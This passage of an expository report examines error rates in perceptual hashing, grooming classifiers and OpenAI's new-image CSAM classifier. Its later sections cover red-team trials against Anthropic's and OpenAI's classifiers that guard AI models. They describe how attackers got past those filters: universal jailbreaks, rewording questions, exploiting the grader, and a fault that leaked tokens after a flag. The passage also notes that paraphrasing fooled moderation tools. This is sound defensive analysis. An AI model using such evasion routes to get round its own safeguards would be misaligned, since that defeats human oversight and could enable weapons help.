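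Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's estimates for large deployments need the same care. They calculated how long an ideal hash would have to be to produce as many collisions as they had observed. On unblurred faces, the 96-bit NeuralHash was equivalent to an ideal hash of about 31 bits, and the 1,152-bit PhotoDNA to one of 34 bits at the stricter threshold and 29 at the looser one. From these lengths they estimated that among 100 million face images, 5.5% would share a NeuralHash with a different image. For PhotoDNA, the share would be 0.5% at the stricter threshold and 16% at the looser one. The method predicted the observed collisions well wherever there were enough to compare, but the PhotoDNA estimate at a threshold of 150 is based on a single false match.

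These percentages apply to a pool in which software compares every image with every other. For them to apply to a platform, its hash list would have to contain 100 million hashes. More uploads mean more false matches in total, but they don't raise the chance that any one upload will match.

Requiring several matches per account keeps many of these errors from getting an account flagged. Against a list of a million similar faces, NeuralHash would wrongly match about 1 face photo in 1,700. A user with 10,000 face photos would average six false matches and, if the errors were independent, have about a one in a trillion chance of reaching Apple's minimum of 30. A user with 50,000 would average 29 false matches and have a roughly even chance of reaching 30. Few people own that many portraits, but the example shows how much Apple's figure depended on its assumed error rate of 1 in a million.

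People also cite a third rate, the share of flags that turn out to be wrong. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's figure of 0.12% for 2024 and find it in line with their estimates for PhotoDNA. According to the European Commission, Meta based that figure on the roughly 1,800 items it restored after appeals, out of 1.5 million it had acted on, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. Its resemblance to the PhotoDNA estimates is a coincidence, because it is a share of the items Meta acted against, not of all the images it checked.

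### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

The best-known claim about PhotoDNA is that its false positive rate is 1 in 50 billion. In a 2023 report to the EU's legislators, the European Commission called this an estimate "based on testing", citing only testimony to the US Congress by PhotoDNA's co-developer, Hany Farid. In that testimony, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) wrote of "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but described no test.

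The one-in-50-billion figure is older than PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2018 article by Farid, which lists requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008. Any tool for finding CSAM had to analyze an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly classify no more than one in 50 billion, correctly classify at least 99%, and avoid extracting or sharing identifiable image content. When the host of SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) read out these criteria, Farid agreed that they had been "set up to fail" and said that any one of them would have been impossible to meet, then or now. Farid seems to have meant detecting CSAM in general, whereas PhotoDNA was built for the easier task of finding copies. Still, none of these sources reports a test in which PhotoDNA met the target. Most likely, the figure began as a design goal, was later given as an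 expected rate in Farid's testimony, and then appeared as a tested rate in the Commission's report.

ICMEC's *PhotoDNA*, from the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, puts the likelihood of a false positive at 1 in 10 billion. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* reports an NCMEC claim that the likelihood is less than 1 in a trillion and that fewer than 2% of copies are missed, but advises caution because no details are available. The ICMEC false-positive figure is at least 100 times the NCMEC one.

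None of these figures is much use without knowing whether it is a rate per image or per comparison. The 2008 requirement refers to images. Farid's testimony also suggests a rate per image, since he compared the figure with the error rate of a Facebook classifier that confused broccoli with marijuana about one time in ten, and concluded that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude to match it. On a platform with a billion uploads a day, one error per 50 billion images would be one false match every 50 days. If the figure is per comparison and the list has 10 million entries, the same platform would get 200,000 false matches a day.

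How badly PhotoDNA did in the 2026 test also depends on whether the claimed false-match rate of 1 in 50 billion is per comparison or per image. If it is per comparison, it is quite close to the 1 in 20.5 billion observed at the stricter threshold, where a single false match is too little evidence to rule the claim out. At the looser threshold, the observed rate was about 80 times the claimed one. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read the claim as a rate per image, as the 2008 wording suggests, and compare it with their own per-image rates, which run from 0.1% to over 10%. On that reading, PhotoDNA falls far short of the claim on faces, but how far depends largely on the number of images assumed to be in the pool.

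This matters outside the laboratory because governments are still deciding how widely to use these tools. In November 2026, new British rules extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, as IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes. By December 1, 594 researchers had signed a letter warning EU institutions that detection technology can't be relied on, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026).

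### Why earlier tests found fewer errors

In a 2023 analysis of PhotoDNA, Martin Steinebach found no false matches at distances below 200. He recommended thresholds of 150 to 175, which he expected to catch more than 99% of copies. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found a false match at a distance of 144.

The choice of pictures probably explains much of this. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found no false matches for PhotoDNA or NeuralHash on photographs without people. In a varied collection, most comparisons are between very different scenes, such as a beach and a kitchen, which the hashes easily distinguish. Front-on portraits are harder to tell apart. They are a fair test because people upload them constantly, but an error rate measured only on portraits will overstate the rate for a whole platform.

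A small test can also miss rare errors. A collection of 10,000 images contains only 50 million pairs. Even at PhotoDNA's looser threshold, with one false match per 640 million pairs of faces, a tester would have only about an 8% chance of seeing one. A tester who saw none would learn very little about a service that makes trillions of comparisons.

The reported miss rates, less than 1% and about 20%, may differ mainly because the testers counted different things as copies. In a typical robustness test, researchers resize or compress an image and check whether the result still matches the original, so every pair is a true copy. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead looked for look-alikes already in their collection, including the similar poses mentioned above. The typical test is closer to what hash matching is for, but it covers only the changes that the tester thought to make. According to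 the Commission's 2023 report, Microsoft introduced new matching software in May 2023 that is better at finding flipped or rotated images and about 350 times faster.

Results from real use fit the milder interpretation of the laboratory tests. Google's reviewers confirmed nearly all of the items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, which would be hard to explain if ordinary uploads produced false matches as often as CelebA portraits do. The evidence therefore supports hash matching followed by human review for known material. It doesn't support reporting people on a hash match alone, as AOL did, because false matches will disproportionately affect people whose harmless photos resemble listed ones.

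### Altered images

None of the images discussed so far were altered to deceive. Deliberate edits can cause both kinds of error. Someone can edit a listed image so that it looks the same to a person but no longer matches the list, or edit a harmless image so that it matches a listed one. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* lists both as known limitations. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports that both kinds of attack on PhotoDNA succeed nearly every time and need no more than a personal laptop.

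False matches and missed images have different remedies. A person who looks at a falsely matching picture will usually see that it is harmless, so human review protects the innocent user if the company reviews its matches and an attacker can't produce enough of them to overwhelm the reviewers. In *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection compares hash matching with radar guns and airport scanners, which also make mistakes but which people keep using, with procedures to handle the errors. This is a good answer to the problem of false matches, but it doesn't address images that escape matching, because no reviewer ever sees them. Finding those images takes a classifier, a user's complaint or some other lead.

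Secrecy helps to some extent, since an attacker who can't run the hash function can't easily check whether an edit has worked. PhotoDNA relied on this until its code leaked. A system that runs on every phone can hardly rely on secrecy, and Educated Guesswork pointed out that concealing NeuralHash would have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system. The hashes also need protection, because a leaked list could reveal something about the abuse images behind it. Deryck and colleagues recovered the rough shapes of an image from its PhotoDNA hash, although the designers had said that nobody could reverse one.

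### What matching offers AI services

Hash matching works for an AI company wherever known material can reappear. The company can screen uploads, as OpenAI does, and also check its training data. A company that collects millions of pictures from the web will probably collect some known CSAM, and it can remove the matches before training, as Amazon has done. If it deletes matches without reporting anyone, a false match does almost no harm, because the company loses one harmless picture out of millions and accuses nobody. It can therefore use a much looser threshold than a service that reports its users. Missed copies are the greater worry, because the model then trains on them.

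The idea extends to text. People share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, and others paste them in with few changes. Once reviewers have confirmed a jailbreak, the service can store a fingerprint of its wording and look for near copies in later traffic. This is quick, takes little computation, and can cover a newly discovered jailbreak before anyone can retrain a classifier. However, many innocent users also start from popular prompt templates, so their requests may look alike, as front-on portraits do. As the list of stored jailbreaks grows, so does the chance that a harmless request will match one. Rewording a prompt is also easier than altering a photograph without visible damage, so the list will mostly stop people who copy jailbreaks without trying to disguise them.

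Matching can't detect new content. Two images generated from the same request may have quite different hashes, and neither will be on a list unless the model has closely reproduced a picture that somebody had already reported. Text raises the same problem, since two sets of dangerous instructions can contain the same steps but have almost no sentences in common.

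## Benchmark tests of classifiers for new images and grooming conversations

Fingerprints can't detect grooming either, so a classifier has to assess what a conversation means. Researchers have compared grooming classifiers on a shared dataset since 2012, and recent ones score almost perfectly on it. But the dataset uses adults posing as children, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the classifiers would work on a real platform. The public had very little data on the errors classifiers make on new abuse images until November 2026, when OpenAI published detailed results for its own classifier.

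### One message or the whole conversation

A message-level classifier scores each message by itself. It can catch a threat or a demand for pictures, but much of what a groomer writes is ordinary. Asking when someone's parents get home is harmless between classmates, but it is a warning sign when an adult asks after weeks of compliments and a request to keep the friendship secret.

A conversation-level classifier gives the whole exchange one score. Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Online Grooming detection employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis*, argue that a single message is rarely enough to identify grooming because several conditions must hold at once, the first being that an adult is talking to a child. Profiles don't establish this, because offenders and children both lie about their ages.

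The severe sexual phases of grooming typically come toward the end of a conversation, so if the software waits for the whole conversation, the offender may already have harmed the child. Early detection means flagging the conversation while someone can still step in. To test it, researchers have to feed in the messages in order and record how many the software processes before it flags the conversation. Repeated checks produce more false alarms, so an early-detection system needs a stricter threshold than one that checks only once, even though it has less evidence to work with.

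Street and colleagues combine message scores into a judgment about the conversation. Their software classifies each message as adult or child and discards those with ambiguous scores. It then calculates how likely each person's mix of labels would be by chance. Suppose it labels 16 of a user's 20 remaining messages as adult. If every label were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time, so the user is probably an adult. With 4 adult messages out of 5, the proportion is the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the time, so the test often can't decide early in a conversation. The test also treats messages as independent, although people have consistent writing habits, so a teenager who writes formally could get a statistically significant adult result.

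The software labels a conversation as grooming if it judges one participant to be significantly adult and the other significantly a child. Identifying the adult also lets a reviewer read only that person's messages, which protects some of the child's privacy. Parents, teachers and coaches also write to children, so Street and colleagues accept that a real service would need further evidence, such as sexual language, before acting.

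### The 2012 competition

PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, included one in 2012 on identifying sexual predators in chat logs. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (2025), a study from Uppsala University, describes the data. The predators' conversations came from Perverted Justice, an American vigilante site whose members posed as children online and published the resulting chats. The other conversations included sexual chats between adults from Omegle, a site that paired strangers, so that software couldn't succeed just by looking for sexual words.

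About 3% of the conversations included a predator. Predators were a much smaller share of users, with 254 among roughly 219,000 in the test set, according to the organizers, Inches and Crestani.

Teams had two tasks, which were to name the predators and to pick out the individual messages that gave them away. The organizers ranked the entries by an F-score, which combines precision P and recall R:

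F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. A smaller β gives more weight to precision, and a larger one gives more weight to recall. The organizers set β to 0.5 for naming people, which penalizes false accusations heavily, and to 3 for finding messages, which penalizes misses.

The winning team in 2012, led by Villatoro-Tello, used a cascade in which one classifier picked out suspicious conversations and a second worked out which participant was the predator. The team named 204 people, of whom 200 were predators, for a precision of 98%, a recall of 79% and an F-score of 0.93. Entries were far worse at finding the relevant messages than at identifying predators from everything they had written. The best entry found 5,790 of the 6,478 relevant messages, but it returned about 63,000 in total, so its precision was only 9% and its F-score 0.48.

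Language models have since reached almost perfect scores on the first task. Street and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins in which a version of Meta's Llama model reached an accuracy of 1, the maximum. The Uppsala researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model by current standards, and it identified predators with an F-score of 0.99 at both β = 1 and β = 0.5. They also sorted the conversations by the predator's tone and found that friendly grooming was easier to distinguish from harmless conversations than grooming with a negative tone. Software with a high average score can therefore still often miss one type of offender.

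Several studies make the task easier by filtering their data before training. They keep only conversations between exactly two people who each sent at least seven messages, on the grounds that shorter ones contain too little information. This filter is reasonable for comparing models, but it removes group chats and the short opening exchanges that early detection most needs to handle.

The dataset also contains a far higher proportion of grooming conversations than ordinary traffic does. A classifier with 99% precision and 99% recall on the dataset would have a precision of only about 3% on traffic in which 1 conversation in 100,000 was grooming.

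### Adults playing children

The more serious weakness is that the main public source of grooming conversations, the Perverted Justice chats, involves no children. Most research on grooming detection uses these chats, according to the Uppsala study. Researchers seldom get real conversations because they are rare, private and painful for the victims.

A decoy wants the offender to incriminate himself and will keep talking until he does, whereas a real child may change the subject, get frightened or stop replying. A classifier trained on decoy conversations therefore has few examples of these reactions. This is a particular problem for Street and colleagues' method, because the "child" messages in its training data were written by adults imitating children.

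The offenders may be unrepresentative too. Street and colleagues cite research that separates offenders who want sexual gratification online from those who want to meet the child, and they expect the two groups to use different language. An operation that aims at arrests will probably catch more offenders from the second group, and it catches only those whom a decoy fooled.

The organizers also labeled the dataset's conversations by source, so everything from Omegle counts as harmless, though some of it may be grooming. Since all the predators came from one website and the harmless chats from others, a model could score well partly by learning what distinguishes the websites, such as the slang of the period or the usual length of a chat. An F-score of 0.99 therefore doesn't show how much of the model's performance comes from recognizing grooming.

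The standard way to check whether a classifier works on new data is to test it on a second dataset. Street and colleagues test their message classifiers on conversations from the same collection used for training, then on a different collection. They treat the first result as a guide to chatrooms like those in the data and the second as an indication of how the method might perform on current platforms. This is a better design than testing on PAN-2012 alone. But the field mostly uses two collections, PAN-2012 and Perverted Justice's own archive, and the predators in PAN-2012 come from that archive, so a classifier that does well on both has still been tested only on predators talking to decoys, who were adults posing as children.

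Both collections are also old. Perverted Justice stopped operating in 2019, and many of its chats are much older. Street and colleagues point out that abbreviations and topics have changed, and that young people have moved from chatrooms to services such as TikTok and Instagram, where they can send disappearing messages, reply to a particular post or switch to a video call. The text available to a classifier may therefore be only part of the conversation.

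A few researchers have obtained real conversations. Cheong and colleagues used chats from MovieStarPlanet, a children's gaming site, and Ngo and colleagues got dark web conversations through a national reporting center and a company that works against child abuse. Neither collection has the decoy problem to the same degree, but both have other limitations. Other researchers can't freely download the MovieStarPlanet data to check the results, and offenders talking on the dark web are hardly typical of the adults who contact children in a game.

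### What companies use

All the grooming detectors that companies have described look at more than one message and end with human review. The companies have published much more about the detectors' designs than about their error rates.

Microsoft began developing the technique behind Project Artemis in November 2018 with the chat and gaming services Kik, The Meet Group, Roblox and Xbox. According to Microsoft's *Detecting online child grooming for sexual purposes*, the technique checks a conversation against a set of text patterns and records which ones match as a list of ones and zeros. Algorithms use this list, with information about the accounts, to estimate the participants' ages, what they are doing and whether someone is trying to conceal it. The result is a risk score, and each company chooses the score at which a conversation goes to a moderator.

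Microsoft also sorted conversations into levels of risk. A plan to meet in person is not a major concern by itself if both people are children. If the two seem to be an adult and a child, but the software has inferred at least one of their ages, the risk is "extreme". If the service knows both ages, the risk is "imminent". The levels combine how serious the conduct would be with how sure the company is that it is happening. This is practical for sorting a queue, but a moderator needs to know which of the two raised the level, because an uncertain case may require more evidence and a certain one may require calling the police.

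The nonprofit Thorn developed its text classifier with members of the Tech Coalition, using a language model instead of fixed patterns. According to Thorn's *New Technology to Help Companies Keep Young People Safe* (2023), the classifier labels each message with categories such as a request to meet a minor, and also scores the conversation as a whole. Moderators see the riskiest conversations first, with the relevant messages highlighted. Thorn says the tool can work in real time, before anyone complains. Thorn's illustration shows a conversation with a grooming risk of 90%. Moderators could take this to mean that nine in ten such conversations are grooming only if someone had checked the scores against real outcomes on their platform.

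Roblox, whose users include many children, built Sentinel to detect patterns in chat over time. When the company released the code in August 2025, it explained that the software scores each of a user's messages by comparing it with examples of ordinary chat and examples of chat that broke Roblox's child-safety rules. Sentinel then examines the user's scores together, so several slightly suspicious messages can lead to a flag even if none would alone. Roblox said Sentinel had helped it send about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025.

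These descriptions show that the designs are sensible, but not how well the tools work. Microsoft's and Thorn's give no precision or recall. Roblox's count of reports shows that its software finds cases worth reporting, but it leaves out the flags that moderators rejected and the grooming that nobody flagged. Yubo's figure, that moderators took no action on 13% of flags, is closer to a measurement, although it combines grooming with new images. Academic models have exact scores on unrealistic data, while the tools that companies run on real children's conversations have almost no published scores.

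### OpenAI's classifier for new images

Developers of image classifiers have an even harder time getting data than developers of grooming classifiers, because possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) describe two solutions in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Some developers train on confirmed CSAM with the help of a body such as NCMEC. Others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, which requires no CSAM but can miss abuse when the child's face isn't in the image or the nudity isn't explicit.

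A company choosing a tool usually can't find out which method the vendor used or how often the tool fails. In April 2026, François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API accounted for most of the use that platforms had disclosed. They urged vendors to publish model cards, as most AI developers already do. These are short documents on a model's intended use, performance and limitations.

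OpenAI did so that November. It trained and tested its classifier with NCMEC's help, using restricted data from past cases, and offered it free to organizations that can review flagged images and report them. The classifier also separately indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers an offline evaluation on a fixed test set and an online evaluation on real traffic.

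The most useful result comes from images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer of these images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 300. Precision would rise from 30% to about 58%, and false flags would fall from 700 to about 220.

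The ratio between the two precisions is 1.92 (1 divided by 0.52) whatever the starting point, but the absolute figures depend on how many of the flagged images were abusive. If 50 of the original 1,000 were, precision would rise only from 5% to 9.6%, and reviewers would still spend most of their time on harmless pictures. The 520 remaining flags can't include more than 520 abusive images, so the old tool's precision can't have been much above 52%. Close to half of its flags on these uploads were therefore wrong, and possibly many more. With hash matching, by contrast, Google's reviewers confirmed more than 99% of the flags.

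The estimate does not establish recall, because two tools can find the same number of abusive images and both miss the same large group of others.

### Why the offline and online results differ

Abusive images are normally far more common in a test set than in real uploads, which alone makes precision higher in testing than in real use. The harmless images also differ. A test set may contain a few thousand carefully chosen pictures, whereas real users upload swimming lessons, rashes for a doctor to look at, adult pornography and drawings in every style. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source safety tools, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI warns about this difference in its model card.

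A developer still needs the offline test to measure recall, which can't be measured from live traffic, and the online test to measure precision. The two results can be safely combined only if the abusive images in the test set resemble those that people upload.

Duplicate images can also distort the offline results. If a test image is nearly identical to one in the training data, the model may classify it correctly only because it memorized the training image. Photographs of abuse often come in series, so removing exact duplicates may not be enough. OpenAI's card has a section on how the company handled duplicates.

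Three early users of the classifier each reported a different measure of its performance. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is the precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The precision there could be higher than 25%, because a company may not issue a ban for every correct flag. The moderation company SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which is the recall for that kind of material.

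These figures suggest that a platform can't predict its own precision from another platform's. It would be wrong to average them or to treat the lowest as a sign that the classifier failed at invideo AI. The three companies were OpenAI's partners, and OpenAI published their results with its own announcement, so the results aren't a substitute for an independent test.

### Children whom the classifier misses

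The main CSAM signal had a recall of 61.3% on images that OpenAI's testers had tagged as showing Black people, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) pointed out this gap in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* and noted that abuse of Black children will probably go undetected more often as a result.

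The gap looks larger when expressed as miss rates. The classifier missed 38.7% of the abusive images tagged as Black and 9.7% to 15.5% of those in the other groups, so it was 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an image tagged as Black. A single overall figure could easily hide this difference. If a tenth of the abusive test images were tagged as Black, with recall of 61.3%, and recall on the rest averaged 88%, overall recall would still be about 85%.

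Nobody has yet established the cause. The training data may contain too few images of Black children, or the tagged images may differ in some other way, such as lighting or the kind of abuse. Rodriguez and colleagues note that OpenAI depends on data from other organizations, and that American racial categories only roughly capture differences in appearance. They also say their conclusion holds only if the test set is realistic. Still, a gap of more than 20 points is too large to dismiss unless the group was very small.

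OpenAI could lower the threshold for everyone, which would find more of these images but also produce more false flags. Lowering it only for Black children would require the system to guess the race of every person in every upload, and some guesses would be wrong. If the training data is the cause, improving it would be preferable. In the meantime, platforms can keep using other detection methods, such as hash matching and user reports.

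The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video, according to ROOST. The weaker results are particularly worrying because a very young child can't report the abuse, so an image may be the only evidence.

Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless welcomed the card, arguing that developers can't fix a gap they conceal and that other vendors' tools may be no better. They are not entirely independent of the project, because one of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which built the classifier into its free review software, Coop, at launch. But their article prominently reports the classifier's worst result, and their main point is hard to dispute. We know about this gap only because OpenAI published it, and other vendors' failure to publish results is not evidence that their products are safer.

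One common objection to publishing such figures is that offenders will learn what a classifier misses. François and colleagues reply that a safety system should have several layers and shouldn't depend on secrecy. Offenders would still learn something from a published gap, but a recall figure for a group is much less useful to them than an explanation of how to alter an image, and platforms need the figure to compensate for the gap.

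The other objection is that no common test exists, so the first vendor to publish results will look bad beside competitors that publish nothing. François and colleagues propose that a body such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a secure set of verified images. Vendors would submit their models and receive results by group and type of material, without access to the images. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests in its card, and ROOST has started a study of the accuracy of CSAM detection tools under Rebecca Portnoff, who earlier led data science at Thorn. A shared test would make the products comparable, but it wouldn't show how precise a classifier is on a particular platform's content. Vendors who submitted many versions could also gradually fit their models to the test.

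### What AI companies can take from this

The case for reading messages in sequence applies almost unchanged to AI monitoring. A question about growing a virus, another about storing it and a third about equipment may each be routine, like single lines in a grooming conversation. A monitor that scores requests one at a time will either miss the combination or flag every part of it. Anthropic's exchange classifier already reads the earlier conversation, and its searches across an account resemble what Sentinel does.

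A groomer can move a child to another app, where the first platform can't monitor the conversation. AI companies have an advantage here because a chatbot conversation takes place entirely on the company's service, and the company's own model writes half of it. An AI user can still split a project between accounts or rival services.

An AI company may not know a user's profession, just as a company screening conversations for grooming may not know a participant's age. Microsoft's risk levels distinguish known ages from inferred ones, and an AI company could likewise distinguish a laboratory whose identity it has verified from a user who writes like a virologist. It should store this distinction separately from the seriousness of the request, so that it doesn't treat uncertainty about who someone is as evidence of bad intent.

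An AI company can also copy the online evaluation by running a new classifier beside the old one, without letting it block anything, and having reviewers examine what either flags. This measures each classifier's precision on real requests. The number of harmful requests that only one classifier found is also the minimum number that the other missed. Unlike with CSAM, the company can legally share some of the difficult text cases with outside testers after removing personal details.

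Error rates by group matter for AI monitors because a monitor can fail to protect some people and wrongly block others. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared how often four commercial text moderation tools, from OpenAI, Google, Clarifai and the Perspective project, flagged comments about different groups. All four treated comments mentioning different sexual orientations unequally, and OpenAI's tool had the largest differences overall.

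Achara and Chhabra's measure compares the share of comments flagged for each group but, unlike recall by group, doesn't account for whether the flags were right. If comments about one group really are more abusive, an accurate tool will flag more of them and score worse. A tool that flagged at random would score very well, as their random baseline did. The study gives good reason to investigate, but a monitor's developers should publish the false positive rate and recall for each group. For an AI service, the groups should include languages and professions as well as race and sex.

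The same study found that the tools' ratings depended heavily on wording. When another language model paraphrased comments that the tools had flagged, three of the four tools rated most of the paraphrases as safe. A manual check found that paraphrasing had removed the harm from 19 of 200 harmful comments in one collection and 16 of 100 in another, which is too few to explain the change. The tools and the paraphrasing model are now old, but a developer can easily repeat the test on any new monitor.

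### Can models that read everything remove the old limits?

Language models solve some of the problems that limited earlier software. The systems of 2012 mostly counted words, while a current model can process months of chat at once, interpret slang and misspellings, and detect when a friendly question repeats one from three weeks earlier. It can also apply a written policy instead of relying on thousands of examples, so a company can change the rules without retraining the model.

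OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models that reason about whether a text breaks a policy supplied by the user. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still be more accurate than such a model, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Developers lack such labeled examples for grooming, so the language model may be the better option there, perhaps as the second stage of a cascade to save time and computing power.

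We also lack a good way to measure how much better the new models are at detecting grooming. They already get top scores on PAN-2012. The Perverted Justice chats have also been on the public web for years, so a language model's training data may well include them, along with discussions that identify the offenders. A high score could therefore partly reflect memorization. Researchers need recent conversations that involve real children and were not in the models' training data. A secure test server like the one proposed for images may be the only acceptable way to use them.

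More context doesn't help a model with facts outside the text. The model can't see what happened on another app or in a video call, and it can only infer a stranger's age, however many messages it reads. When someone asks biology questions, no model could reliably tell from the transcript alone whether they are a legitimate researcher or a careful impostor.

A benchmark also cannot establish how much harm a monitor misses in use. Comparing two monitors gives a partial answer. Suppose each finds 100 harmful conversations and 80 are found by both, for a total of 120. If the monitors' misses were independent, the usual estimate of the true number would be 100 × 100 / 80, or 125, so both would have missed only five. But monitors trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. If both were poor at detecting grooming in Somali, for example, they could miss hundreds of such conversations even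 though their detections largely overlapped.

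## Attack trials on the classifiers that guard AI models

A company can pay people to attack a monitor and count how often they get through. This practice, called red-teaming, can reveal harm that comparing two monitors can't, because both miss it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such trials for the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Some skilled people have got past the newest filters, but it took them many hours.

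### How a company builds the filter

Anthropic begins with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. The list of allowed topics is essential because without it the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

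Anthropic then generates training examples with a language model that it has not trained to refuse. The model writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate a new training set.

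Developers of the classifiers that guard AI models can generate synthetic attacks, whereas US law forbids developers of CSAM classifiers from generating examples. But a model writes the synthetic attacks, and they may differ from what real attackers write. The decoy chats used in grooming research have the same weakness.

The classifier also has to work on unfinished text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each token, Anthropic's 2025 output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. The service can't take back a decision to stop, so what matters is the highest estimate so far:

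mₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

Suppose a classifier's harm estimates for the first three tokens of a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is cut off at the second token, even though the third estimate is low again. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the running maximum, which penalizes the classifier for even one high estimate.

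The linear probe in the 2026 system raises a related problem. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly. If two answers share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a 50% score for the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to smooth out spikes. They then weight the training error at each position by:

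wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

Here z is the averaged score, and a positive value means "probably harmful". A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm in a harmless answer.

A probe also takes little computation. In the researchers' example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

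The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the decision on that traffic then depends on a nearly equal mix of the two scores. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and the separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. A cascade needs this kind of difference between its stages. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, such as those a virologist might make.

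### The first trials

In its first trial, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Software compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and counted the attack on that question as a success if the answer had at least half as much detail. Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

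That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could hardly have released it. The better-known figures, a 0.38-point rise in refusals and 23.7% more computing, belong to a later version tested with machine-generated attacks. Those attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The rise in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 more refusals, and it was not statistically significant. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so quoting them together with the 0.38-point rise combines results from two different systems.

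Anthropic then opened a public demonstration in February 2025, in which people tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did over the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service in two respects. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the system.

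The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the first trial, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because, in its view, making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step would have only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten.

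That calculation is too favorable to the defense, because an attacker can retry a failed step, look it up elsewhere or ask another company's model, and an expert may need help with only one step. Willison's objection is therefore strongest when the attacker is an expert, and Anthropic's argument is strongest when the attacker is a novice. Reporting results for each question would help readers assess both arguments. In the first trial, only four reports described a successful attack on the hardest question, while more than 30 did so for the easiest.

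OpenAI has since rewarded partial success too. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes an April 2026 bounty that offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation, with smaller awards for partial results. The bounty covered only OpenAI's desktop coding tool.

The scoring can also mislead. The most successful participants in Anthropic's first trial mostly succeeded by exploiting the grader instead of defeating the filter. Some reworded forbidden questions until they were nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored well because of their length. Anthropic thinks many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

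One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let the service release up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised a flag. A laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

### Judging the request and the answer together

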